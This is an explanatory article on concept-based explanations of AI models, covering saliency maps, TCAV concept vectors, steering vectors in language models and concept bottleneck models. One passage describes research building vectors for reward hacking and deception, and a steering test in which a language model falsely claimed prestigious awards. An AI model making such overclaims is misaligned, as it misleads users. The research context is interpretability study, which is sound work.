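# Concept-Based Explanations and User Reasoning: Can People Explain Black-Box AI in Their Own Terms?

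## What it means for users to put their reasoning into an explanation

Concept-based explanations describe an AI system's decisions through properties that people already have words for, such as "striped" or "close to a cyclist". Most other explanations use the quantities the system computes with, such as the pixels of an image or the activations of artificial neurons. Some researchers want the human terms to come from the person who receives the explanation. Lee, Sandoval and Cruz (2025), in *Human Decision-Making Concepts with Goal-Oriented Reasoning for Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report a method that lets users "insert their own high-level thinking" into explanations of an agent that learned to act by trial and error. *Learning to Explain* similarly aims to bring human cognition into the procedure that produces the explanation. "Inserting" one's thinking could mean anything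 from picking the wording of a question to retraining the agent, and the evidence needed to support the claim depends on which is meant.

### Black boxes, explanations and concepts

A black box is a model whose computation people cannot understand as reasons, even if they can inspect its numbers. A neural network that classifies photographs turns each image into a long series of activations, the outputs of its artificial neurons, and then into a score for every class. Its owner can print all of these values and still not know why the network scored a photograph as a zebra. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the problem as a gap between the model's space, whose axes are pixels and activations, and a human space, whose axes are concepts. An interpretation is a function from the model's space to the human one. They add that this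 function need not be perfect. It may fail on some of the model's states, and it cannot cover every concept a person might have.

Researchers disagree about how opaque modern networks are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of neuron responses have one main function. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team, after long seeking a full account of networks' mechanisms, has moved towards safety research with nearer-term benefits. Even if Cammarata is right, the term "black box" is still useful, because someone who can name what each neuron responds to still has to work out which of many thousands of responses determined a particular decision.

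An explanation is any output that offers a person grounds for the model's decision, such as a highlighted image, a sentence or a table of gains and losses. A concept is a property with a human meaning that can be present or absent in an input. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a function c: X → [0, 1], where X is the set of possible inputs, 1 means present, 0 means absent and values in between are degrees. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) uses the term more loosely, to cover human-defined symbols such as *red*, *striped* or *handle*, prototypes, and concept bases that an algorithm finds without human labels. For an agent that acts in the world, the input is a situation, so *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement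 Learning* (2025) defines its basic concepts as yes-or-no functions of the situation. An example would be "a pedestrian is within two metres". Designers can build concepts into a model so that its predictions depend on them, or analysts can use concepts to examine a model trained without them.

### Why highlighted pixels often fail

The best-known explanation of an image classifier is the saliency map, a copy of the image with the influential pixels highlighted. A simple way to compute one is to take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a slight change in that pixel would change the score.

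An attribution map shows only which parts of an image influenced a model's decision. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird species. The maps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical, and a viewer can only guess whether the colour, texture or shape of a body part determined the prediction. *CRAFT* (2022) makes the same criticism by distinguishing "where" a model looks from "what" it sees there.

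Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relies on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to classify by the object or by the caption, so they checked which it used by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions. Then 50 online workers looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and rated how much the object and the caption had each mattered. The workers were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

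That study was small and covered two map types. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps improved performance in some, though null results and even declines were common. The maps helped more often when people had to judge the AI, such as by predicting its output, than when they had to judge the image. The method used to make the maps mattered surprisingly little, which suggests that the problem is the format itself.

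*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) attributes the difficulty of interpreting pixel weights to their level of abstraction. People reason by grouping similar examples under a concept, and pixel weights belong to no such group. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that users rarely want only the reason for the predicted class. They may want to know why the model chose this class over another, or why it placed the object in a broad category such as "vehicle", and a standard saliency map does not distinguish these questions. Concept-based explanations are not guaranteed to help, however, since the method in *CRAFT* significantly improved human performance in only two of three test scenarios.

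### States, actions, rewards and values

Lee and colleagues work with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the consequences of what it does. At each step the agent is in a state, a description of its current situation. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state, often with some randomness. A policy is the rule that assigns an action to each state. The value of an action is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

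Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action, E is the expected value, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. It can be 1 for a short task with a definite end. An agent that has learned good estimates of Q picks the action with the highest estimate. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the estimates or the policy itself, which makes the agent a black box in the sense above.

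*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) studies a delivery robot that crosses an office building and has to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. The paper uses costs where the formula above uses rewards, so the signs are flipped. Suppose the robot is at a junction where the short corridor takes 5 minutes with 0.5 expected collisions, and the long route takes 10 minutes with 0.1. If each minute counts for 1 point of cost and each collision for 20, the short corridor has a value of −5 − 10 = −15 and the long route −10 − 2 = −12, so the robot takes the long route. The ratio of 20 to 1 is its goal priority, the relative weight it gives to one goal over another. Because the long route avoids 0.4 expected collisions but takes 5 more minutes, the robot prefers it whenever a collision has more than 12.5 times the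 weight of a minute.

### Three things "inserting reasoning" can mean

An office manager sees the robot go the long way and wants to know why. Her own thinking can enter at three places.

The user can choose the terms in which an analyst tests the model. Suppose she suspects that the robot avoids people. She collects camera images with and without people nearby, and an analyst uses concept vectors (explained in the next section) to test whether the network's internal response to that difference affects the value it gives to the short corridor. The result depends on the network, so the test may show that people make no difference. It also won't reveal causes she didn't think of, such as glare from a glass wall lowering the corridor's value.

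Kim and colleagues ran this sort of test, based on the signs doctors use for diagnosis, on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For mild disease, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, which was consistent with its tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight. The test let her ask about the network in her own terms but gave her no way to make that change.

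The manager can also choose what the explanation shows or stresses. She might ask why the robot did not take the short corridor, and want the answer in minutes and collisions. Sukkerd and colleagues generate answers like this, explaining that the alternative would be 5 minutes faster but would add 0.4 expected collisions, and that the gain is not worth the loss. Their software picks the alternatives itself, though they note that a user's query could set the target. Her choice changes the explanation but not the robot's plan or priorities. The explanation can mislead even if every number in it is correct, for instance if it covers time and privacy but leaves out collisions.

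A well-chosen comparison can still help people considerably. Sukkerd and colleagues gave 99 participants a set of priorities, expressed in dollars per second, per collision and so on, and asked whether a robot's route was the best one by those priorities. About half saw the route with its estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness; the others also saw how it contrasted with alternative routes. The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high in the group that saw the contrast. The effect matters most when the robot's priorities differ from the user's. The reported coefficients imply that a typical participant then judged correctly about 44 percent of the time without the contrast and 75 percent with it. Participants were no less confident in these cases, so without the contrast they had little warning that the robot's priorities differed from their own. However, this robot planned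 from costs that its designers had written down, whereas with a learned network somebody first has to establish what the trade-off is.

Finally, the manager can have the model changed so that it uses her concepts or priorities. If she thinks a collision is worth 10 minutes and engineers retrain the robot on that basis, the short corridor scores −5 − 5 = −10 and the long route −10 − 1 = −11, so the robot now takes the short corridor. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) surveys systems that let users make such changes and separates two benefits, understanding and control. Its opening example is EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows which words count towards "work" or "personal" and lets the user raise or lower their weights directly. *State2Explanation* (2023) uses the same concept-based explanations to inform people and to speed up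 the agent's learning. But an explanation of the retrained robot describes a different model, so it does not explain why the old one took the long route yesterday.

Lee and colleagues combine elements of these three by training agents to represent different concepts and goal priorities and then generating explanations in those terms. Their phrase about inserting high-level thinking leaves unclear which of the three the user is doing.

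### Faithful, plausible and understood

However users add their reasoning to an explanation, we can ask whether the explanation is true of the model, whether people believe it, and whether they learn anything from it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished the first two, and later work relies on this distinction. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the model's decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. People understand a system through a mental model, a working picture of its behavior that they use to predict what it will do. An explanation improves their understanding if their mental model predicts the system better afterward.

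An explanation can have any one of these properties without the other two. Suppose glare really is the cause: it hides obstacles in glass-walled corridors, and the robot's network has learned to predict collisions there.

- "It keeps away from the offices so as not to disturb people" is plausible only. The manager believes it, expects the robot to use the short corridor on Sundays when the offices are empty, and is wrong.
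- A complete log of the activations and values behind the decision is faithful only. It contains what produced the choice, but nobody is persuaded by it or can predict the next route from it.
- "It avoids corridors with blue carpet" brings understanding only. Carpet plays no part in the computation, and the staff find the idea silly. But the glass-walled corridors in this building happen to have blue carpet, so anyone who applies the rule predicts the robot correctly.

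The carpet rule gives users what Teso and colleagues call a functional mental model, which is good enough for working with the system. A structural model would include how the system operates, and would still hold if the carpet were different.

Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing rationale that has nothing to do with how the model reached it. Real methods easily produce such rationales. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote learns to sound like them, but this doesn't guarantee that its explanations reflect how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose fluent explanations of their own answers can omit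 the computations that influenced them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect reports of plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing to explain. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) notes that users may also disbelieve an accurate, easy-to-follow explanation because it contradicts what they expected.

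Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlighted words, and their decisions improve, although the highlights never reflect how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Researchers have not settled how to measure the degree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

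These distinctions also matter when users change the model itself, because training can alter the explanation without much changing the decision. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured square that usually appeared with a certain garment. They then trained networks with human-style guidance that marked the garment as the relevant part of the image. Training objectives that pushed the network's saliency map towards the garment raised the share of highlighted importance on the right region by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points once the misleading cue no longer matched the garment. Objectives that changed the training images, for example by showing the garment alone, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Explanations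 did not reliably become more faithful when the map looked better or the network became more robust.

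## Testing a trained model for a concept the user supplies

People who cannot retrain a model can still test whether its output is sensitive to a concept they choose. The best-known method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in the same paper as their experiment on saliency maps. The concept can be one that nobody considered when training the model. Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image classifiers for sensitivity to textures, colours, and the gender and race of people in the pictures, none of which were classes the networks had been trained to recognise.

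### From examples to a score

Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. She collects pictures of striped things and a contrast set, which in the original method consists of random pictures. She may not need many, since Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine to show that a network associated dumbbells with arms.

An analyst then picks a layer of the network and records its activations f(x) for every picture x. If the layer has m neurons, f(x) is a point in m-dimensional space. The analyst fits a linear classifier to find a flat boundary in this space between the striped pictures and the contrast pictures. The concept vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

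A good boundary shows only that stripes leave a trace in the layer. Whether the trace affects the output depends on the rest of the network, h, which turns the layer's activations into a score for "zebra". The gradient ∇h lists how fast that score would rise with each activation. Projecting it on the concept vector gives the sensitivity of the score to stripes:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added up. If S(x) is positive, a tiny push of the activations in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score for picture x. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this holds:

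TCAV = (number of zebra pictures with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra pictures)

The score doesn't measure the size of S(x). A score of 0.9 means that a push towards stripes would raise the model's output for the class in nine pictures out of ten, whether by a lot or by very little.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting, typically 500 times, with new random contrast pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to compare the resulting scores with 0.5, halving the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one layer, this test rejected a "dotted" vector that had a high score for zebras. Yeh and colleagues describe a variant that compares the scores with those of fake concepts made from random pictures.

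The test is fairly easy to pass. If scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, 500 runs are enough to make an average of 0.52 statistically significant. Every run uses the same concept pictures, so the test cannot show whether another person's pictures of stripes would have given a different result.

### A worked example

The office manager suspects that the delivery robot avoids people. To test this, an analyst can use the value that the network gives to the short corridor instead of the class score. If the robot's reward has named parts, the analyst can test the value of each part separately. The manager picks five situations in which the robot went the long way. In this simplified example, the layer has two neurons, and her pictures of people give the vector (0.6, 0.8). A colleague's pictures of people give (−0.6, 0.8).

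| Situation | Gradient | S with (0.6, 0.8) | S with (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | −2.0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (0.5, 1) | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| TCAV score | | 3/5 | 2/5 |

With the manager's pictures, a push towards "people" would raise the short corridor's value in three of the five situations, which counts against her suspicion. With her colleague's pictures, it would raise the value in only two. The sign of the effect differs between the two sets of pictures in three of the five situations, although the robot and the situations are the same.

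The manager chooses the concept, the pictures that define it, the contrast set and the situations, and she or the analyst chooses the layer. The test's result depends on the network's gradients, but her pictures determine which direction is labeled "people", so she can change the result without meaning to. She also needs access to activations and gradients, which companies that sell closed models usually do not give customers.

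There is some evidence that TCAV scores track what a network relies on. In the experiment with captions written into pictures, Kim and colleagues compared the scores with the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions. For cucumbers, the image concept's score and the accuracy without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable. For cabs, judging by both measures, the networks relied mainly on the image however reliable the captions were.

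Users can also check what a vector represents by sorting new pictures by their similarity to it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes using a "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

### Same word, different pictures

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, found that the problem in the worked example is common in practice. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and took examples of the same 32 concepts from two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The resulting vectors recognised their concepts well, scoring a picture with the concept above one without it an average of 92 percent of the time in ADE20k and 88 percent in Pascal.

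However, the two vectors for a concept pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, averaged less than 0.1 over the 32 concepts. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and 0.006 for "bag". The two vectors in the worked example are more similar than this average, at 0.28. Different directions can easily produce different TCAV scores, though they don't always, because only the sign of each projection counts.

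Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the mix of pictures is responsible. For example, dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. Other concept methods were just as sensitive to the collection. A method that labels single neurons gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the collection, including one labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. They advise using example pictures that resemble the model's training data, but admit that this is hard because few large collections have concept labels.

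The contrast pictures, which are examples without the concept, matter too, though users tend to give them less thought. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) derives the average and spread of a concept vector from the distributions of the concept and non-concept examples. It shows that the vector can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of non-concept examples.

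In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show how the choice of contrast pictures can affect a medical explanation. They trained a network to recognise melanoma and fitted vectors for signs that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. The linear classifiers were right only 50 to 65 percent of the time when the contrast pictures were random, and 60 to 75 percent when experts had marked the sign as absent from those pictures. But with the expert-marked pictures, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, although the two are opposites. This is probably because both vectors were fitted with the same contrast pictures.

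Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could support an interpretation, even though the resulting TCAV scores looked plausible. The scores mostly agreed across layers, and irregular signs had high scores for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. A user who hadn't compared the vectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong with the explanation.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

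An explanation such as "it is a bathroom because there is a toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is realistic by training simple classifiers on a network's features and comparing how well they recognised concepts and classes. Their measure, normalised average precision, adjusts for how common each concept or class is. The median was 7.6 percent for the concepts in Broden, a standard dataset for concept-based explanations, and 37.5 percent for the scene classes that researchers use those concepts to explain. For a dataset of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3 percent for concepts and 65.9 percent for species.

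The class "bathroom" had a recognition score of 43 percent. The five concepts that another concept-based method ranked as most important to it had lower scores: toilet (40), shower (19), countertop (13), bathtub (11) and screen door (10). If toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms, "toilet" may appear in the explanation because toilets are usually found in bathrooms, not because the network detects toilets first and uses them to identify the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, but say this does not guarantee a correct explanation.

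A study with 125 online workers tested how many concepts people can handle. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a picture, and the explanation turned the ticks into scores for four possible classes. With 8 concepts to check, participants found 72 percent of those present and took a median of 17 seconds per picture. With 32, they found 57 percent and took 46 seconds. The class with the highest score matched the model's prediction about 64 percent of the time with either number of concepts. Participants who saw ten example pictures per class instead of concepts predicted the model's output correctly 60 percent of the time and took 12 seconds. Most participants preferred explanations with 8 to 32 concepts. A user is therefore likely to benefit more from testing a few concepts she cares about than from receiving a ranking of several hundred.

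### Layers that disagree and concepts that overlap

A concept has a separate vector in each layer of a network. Nicolson and colleagues built a set of artificial images, called Elements, in which they controlled the shapes, colours and textures that define each class. In a network trained on these images, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Both layers represented shapes well enough for a linear classifier to recognise them more than 93 percent of the time. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones.

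To find out how common this is, they calculated a consistency score:

consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

Here p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above that of random vectors. The consistency is 1 if the direction of the influence is the same in all layers and 0 if the layers are split evenly. If the direction is the same in three layers out of four, the consistency is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts in the photographs, so the direction is usually the same across layers. But the consistency was 0.5 or lower in 23 percent of cases for the artificial images and 14 percent for the photographs, and someone who tests a single layer can't tell whether they have one of these cases.

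Fitting the vectors better would not fully remove the differences between layers. Nicolson and colleagues proved that vectors in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats along the direction of the first vector, which is unlikely in real networks. They interpret the vectors from different layers as capturing different aspects of the same concept.

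Concepts can also become entangled, so that a vector for one partly represents another. Nicolson and colleagues made a version of Elements in which every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could have other colours too. They tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so it probably did not need the colour. The score for "red" was still high, as if the network relied on it, because the "red" vector had come to resemble the "triangle" vector. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost as similar as two vectors fitted separately to the same concept.

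Many concepts occur together like this outside the laboratory. If people in the robot's building are mostly seen in bright, glass-walled corridors, a vector for "people" may partly represent glare. The manager can check for this by fitting a second vector for glare and comparing the two. She can also contrast pictures of people in dark corridors with pictures of empty, bright ones.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and checking whether the similarities between related vectors make sense. For image networks, they also recommend checking whether a vector depends on position, because it can come to mean "stripes on the left" if the stripes in the example pictures are on the left. In the melanoma study, the vector for dark borders responded mostly to the top edge of the picture. Flipping the example pictures at random made the classifiers more accurate, but the vector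 remained lopsided. For closely related concepts, Kim and colleagues suggest using one as the contrast for the other, such as dots and meshes for stripes. As Yeh and colleagues point out, this indicates which concept matters more, so a user who wants to know whether stripes matter at all still needs the ordinary test.

These checks can expose a bad vector, but only a causal test can show what would happen to the prediction if the concept were removed from the image.

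### Who gets to teach the concept

Collecting pictures and inspecting similarity tables is a lot of work for a lay user, and several groups have built tools to make it easier. In HuTCH (Human Teachable Concept Highlighter), by Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, an expert teaches the concepts and lay people learn from them. The researchers wanted to help volunteers tell bees from wasps. In each of 200 pictures of bees, an insect specialist marked one region with hair and one without. In each of 200 pictures of wasps, the specialist marked one region with the narrow "pinch-waist" and one without. The researchers generated altered copies of these regions, then fitted a concept vector for each feature in a network that already classified the insects with high accuracy.

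The network first classifies a new picture as a bee or a wasp, which determines whether the tool looks for hair or a pinch-waist. The tool then cuts the picture into overlapping rectangles, runs each through the network and highlights those whose activations align best with the concept vector. On 120 test pictures, the researchers scored the tool's highlight by dividing the area it shared with an expert's highlight by the total area the two highlights covered. The best single rectangle averaged 0.28, against 0.16 for a rectangle chosen with a saliency map. Combining the best two rectangles from each method raised the averages to 0.31 and 0.19.

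HuTCH leaves out TCAV's gradient step, so its highlight shows where the network detects something like "hair", even if hair had no influence on the prediction "bee". That is acceptable for a teaching aid, since the volunteers need to learn the expert's reasons, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know why the network made its prediction. Mirhaji and colleagues compared highlights and did not test whether volunteers learned anything.

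Tools for people without AI training often ask users to interpret concepts that someone or something else has supplied, rather than supply their own. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) built *ConceptExplainer*, an interface in which software finds groups of similar image patches and calculates their TCAV scores, and users browse and annotate the results. They contrast it with ConceptExtract, an earlier system designed for experts, in which users refine and label the patches themselves.

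AI models can now do much of the collecting and labelling. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a method in which a vision-language model rates how strongly each image shows each concept on a list. The researchers fit concept vectors to these ratings and then calculate the same kind of gradient projection as TCAV for large models that process both images and text. The user has to supply only the concept names, but the labelling model's ratings then determine what each concept means, in place of the user's own understanding.

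### Concept vectors in language models

Many researchers working with language models skip the linear classifier and subtract the average activation of the contrast examples from that of the concept examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) lists this difference of means as one alternative to the original method. Another replaces the vector with a region of the activation space, for concepts that a flat boundary cannot separate.

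Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, used the difference of means to build vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (collecting credit without doing the task). A person writes a short description of each contrast. A language model then writes 1,000 stories for each side, in five languages and ten genres, at about 48 cents per pair.

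The number of examples affected the vector's direction more than its ability to recognise the concept. With 8 stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well, but two vectors built from different stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. The similarity rose above 0.9 with 128 stories and reached 0.99 with two separate halves of the full set. So a user with a handful of examples may get a vector that separates new examples well but whose direction depends largely on which examples she happened to choose. More examples fix this instability, but not the kind that Ramaswamy and colleagues found when the two sets of pictures came from different sources.

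The opposite chosen for a concept also helps define it. Scherbakov and colleagues treat the pair as the unit because honesty as opposed to deception may be a different direction from honesty as opposed to tact. Which model wrote the stories mattered little, at least for recognition, since vectors from one model's stories classified the other model's stories almost perfectly. The vectors also transferred to real text. Another language model checked the chat messages and web pages that ranked highest for each pair, and confirmed at least one clear example for every pair and at least 64 for about nine pairs in ten.

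Researchers often test such vectors by steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activations while the model generates text. When Scherbakov and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards overclaiming and asked why a user should choose it over its competitors, the model generated an answer claiming it had won prestigious awards.

An alternative to user-defined vectors is to have an algorithm find features without being given a concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. People or language models then name the directions. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 500 concepts in two small language models, with 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above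 one without it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and is high only if the output shows the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
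| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

A user with labelled examples detected concepts much better than one who trusted the automatic labels. Using the examples to pick the autoencoder feature closed most of the gap, so the labels were a large part of the problem. Counting words, which does not use the model's internals, worked nearly as well as the best vectors, so high detection accuracy is weak evidence that a vector captures something the model uses. The linear classifier, which TCAV uses to find its vector, was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering.

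Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results understate how well sparse autoencoders work. They matched features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches from each selection. Steering with these features worked almost as well as a fine-tuning method that Wu and colleagues had used as a reference, but less well than prompting. Keeping only the best matches favours the autoencoder, because it shows that some features fit a human label well, but not that a user will find a feature for the concept she has in mind. For image models, *SwordBench* (2026) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders often fail to give cleaner concept vectors than simple linear classifiers, despite the theoretical case for them.

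In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared six ways of building a concept vector, both for detecting the concept and for changing a model's behaviour, across 15 tasks and ten language models. They specified each concept through controlled contrasts, such as "she" and "he" in the same sentence. Vectors from activations were best at detection, while vectors from gradients, which measure how the model's prediction error would change, were best at changing behaviour. The same examples can thus give a user two different vectors under the name she chose, one that detects her concept and another that changes what the model does.

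## Making decisions pass through human concepts

Analysts using concept vectors have to show separately that a concept affects the model's output. A concept bottleneck model builds in that connection by first predicting a set of named concepts and then basing its decision on those predictions. Researchers used this approach to recognise faces and animals around 2009, and Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived it for deep neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They wanted a radiologist to be able to ask whether a model would still grade a knee as badly arthritic if it had found no bone spur.

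### From input to concepts to decision

A bottleneck has two parts. The concept part, g, turns an input x into a list of scores ĉ, one for each concept. The decision part, f, turns the scores into a prediction ŷ:

ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

The hats mark predictions, while c and y without hats are the true values that people recorded in the training data. Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was identifying a bird's species, out of 200, from 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They started from ordinary networks, resized one layer so that it had one neuron per concept, and added a penalty for wrong concept scores during training. The training data therefore needs concept labels, but new inputs don't.

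They compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and g learns to predict them. The two parts work together only after training.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising (task loss) + λ × (concept loss), where a loss measures how wrong the predictions are. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning.

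| Training | Knee grade, typical error (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified | Birds misidentified after a change of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck models were no less accurate than the ordinary network on the knee X-rays, and a few percentage points less accurate on the bird photographs. On the X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it. For the test in the last column, the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The bottleneck models lost less accuracy than the ordinary network, probably because many species share a concept such as "black wing",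 so the concept isn't tied to one background. Koh and colleagues warn that a different set of concepts might not help in this way.

They also fitted linear classifiers for the concepts to an ordinary network's activations, as TCAV does. These classifiers got 9.3 percent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3 percent for the bottleneck models. If the concepts are known in advance, it is better to train the model on them.

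### Correcting a concept

Suppose engineers rebuild the delivery robot with a bottleneck. At the junction it gives the short corridor a score p for "person in the way" and a score b for "floor obstructed", and calculates the corridor's value as

V = −5 − 8p − 6b

The long route is still worth −12. One morning p is 0.9 and b is 0.2, so V = −5 − 7.2 − 1.2 = −13.4 and the robot takes the long route. The office manager looks down the corridor and sees a coat stand but no person. She sets p to 0, which raises V to −6.2, and the robot takes the short corridor. Setting b to 0 instead would have raised V only to −12.2, and the robot would still have taken the long route. By changing one score at a time, she learns that the robot chose the long route because it mistook the coat stand for a person.

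Koh and colleagues call this a test-time intervention. They simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones, always in the same order. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. With the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and the error fell substantially only after they had corrected several groups. No people took part in these tests. The bird results are also optimistic because the simulated expert never misjudged a visible attribute.

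How much a correction helps depends on how the model was trained. Independent bottlenecks gained the most, because their decision part had learned from true values, which are what corrections supply. Without corrections, they did slightly worse than the others on the knee task. In a joint bottleneck with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), replacing the scores with the true values made the knee grades slightly less accurate. Corrections also helped less when the decision part was a simple weighted sum, as in the robot example, and the researchers could not say why.

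A correction affects only one decision, so the robot will mistake the coat stand for a person again unless someone retrains it. A correction also doesn't show cause and effect outside the model. If arthritis causes swelling, a model can reasonably use swelling to predict arthritis, but reducing the swelling would not cure the disease. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, adds that users can set concepts in advance as hints, for example when a radiologist already knows that a patient has bone spurs. In all these cases, users supply values for concepts that the designers chose. To add their own concepts, they would need labelled examples and retraining.

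### How a score carries more than its name

The manager's correction makes sense only if p measures nothing but whether a person is in the way. Joint training does not guarantee this, because the model gets more decisions right if p also carries other useful information, which is called leakage.

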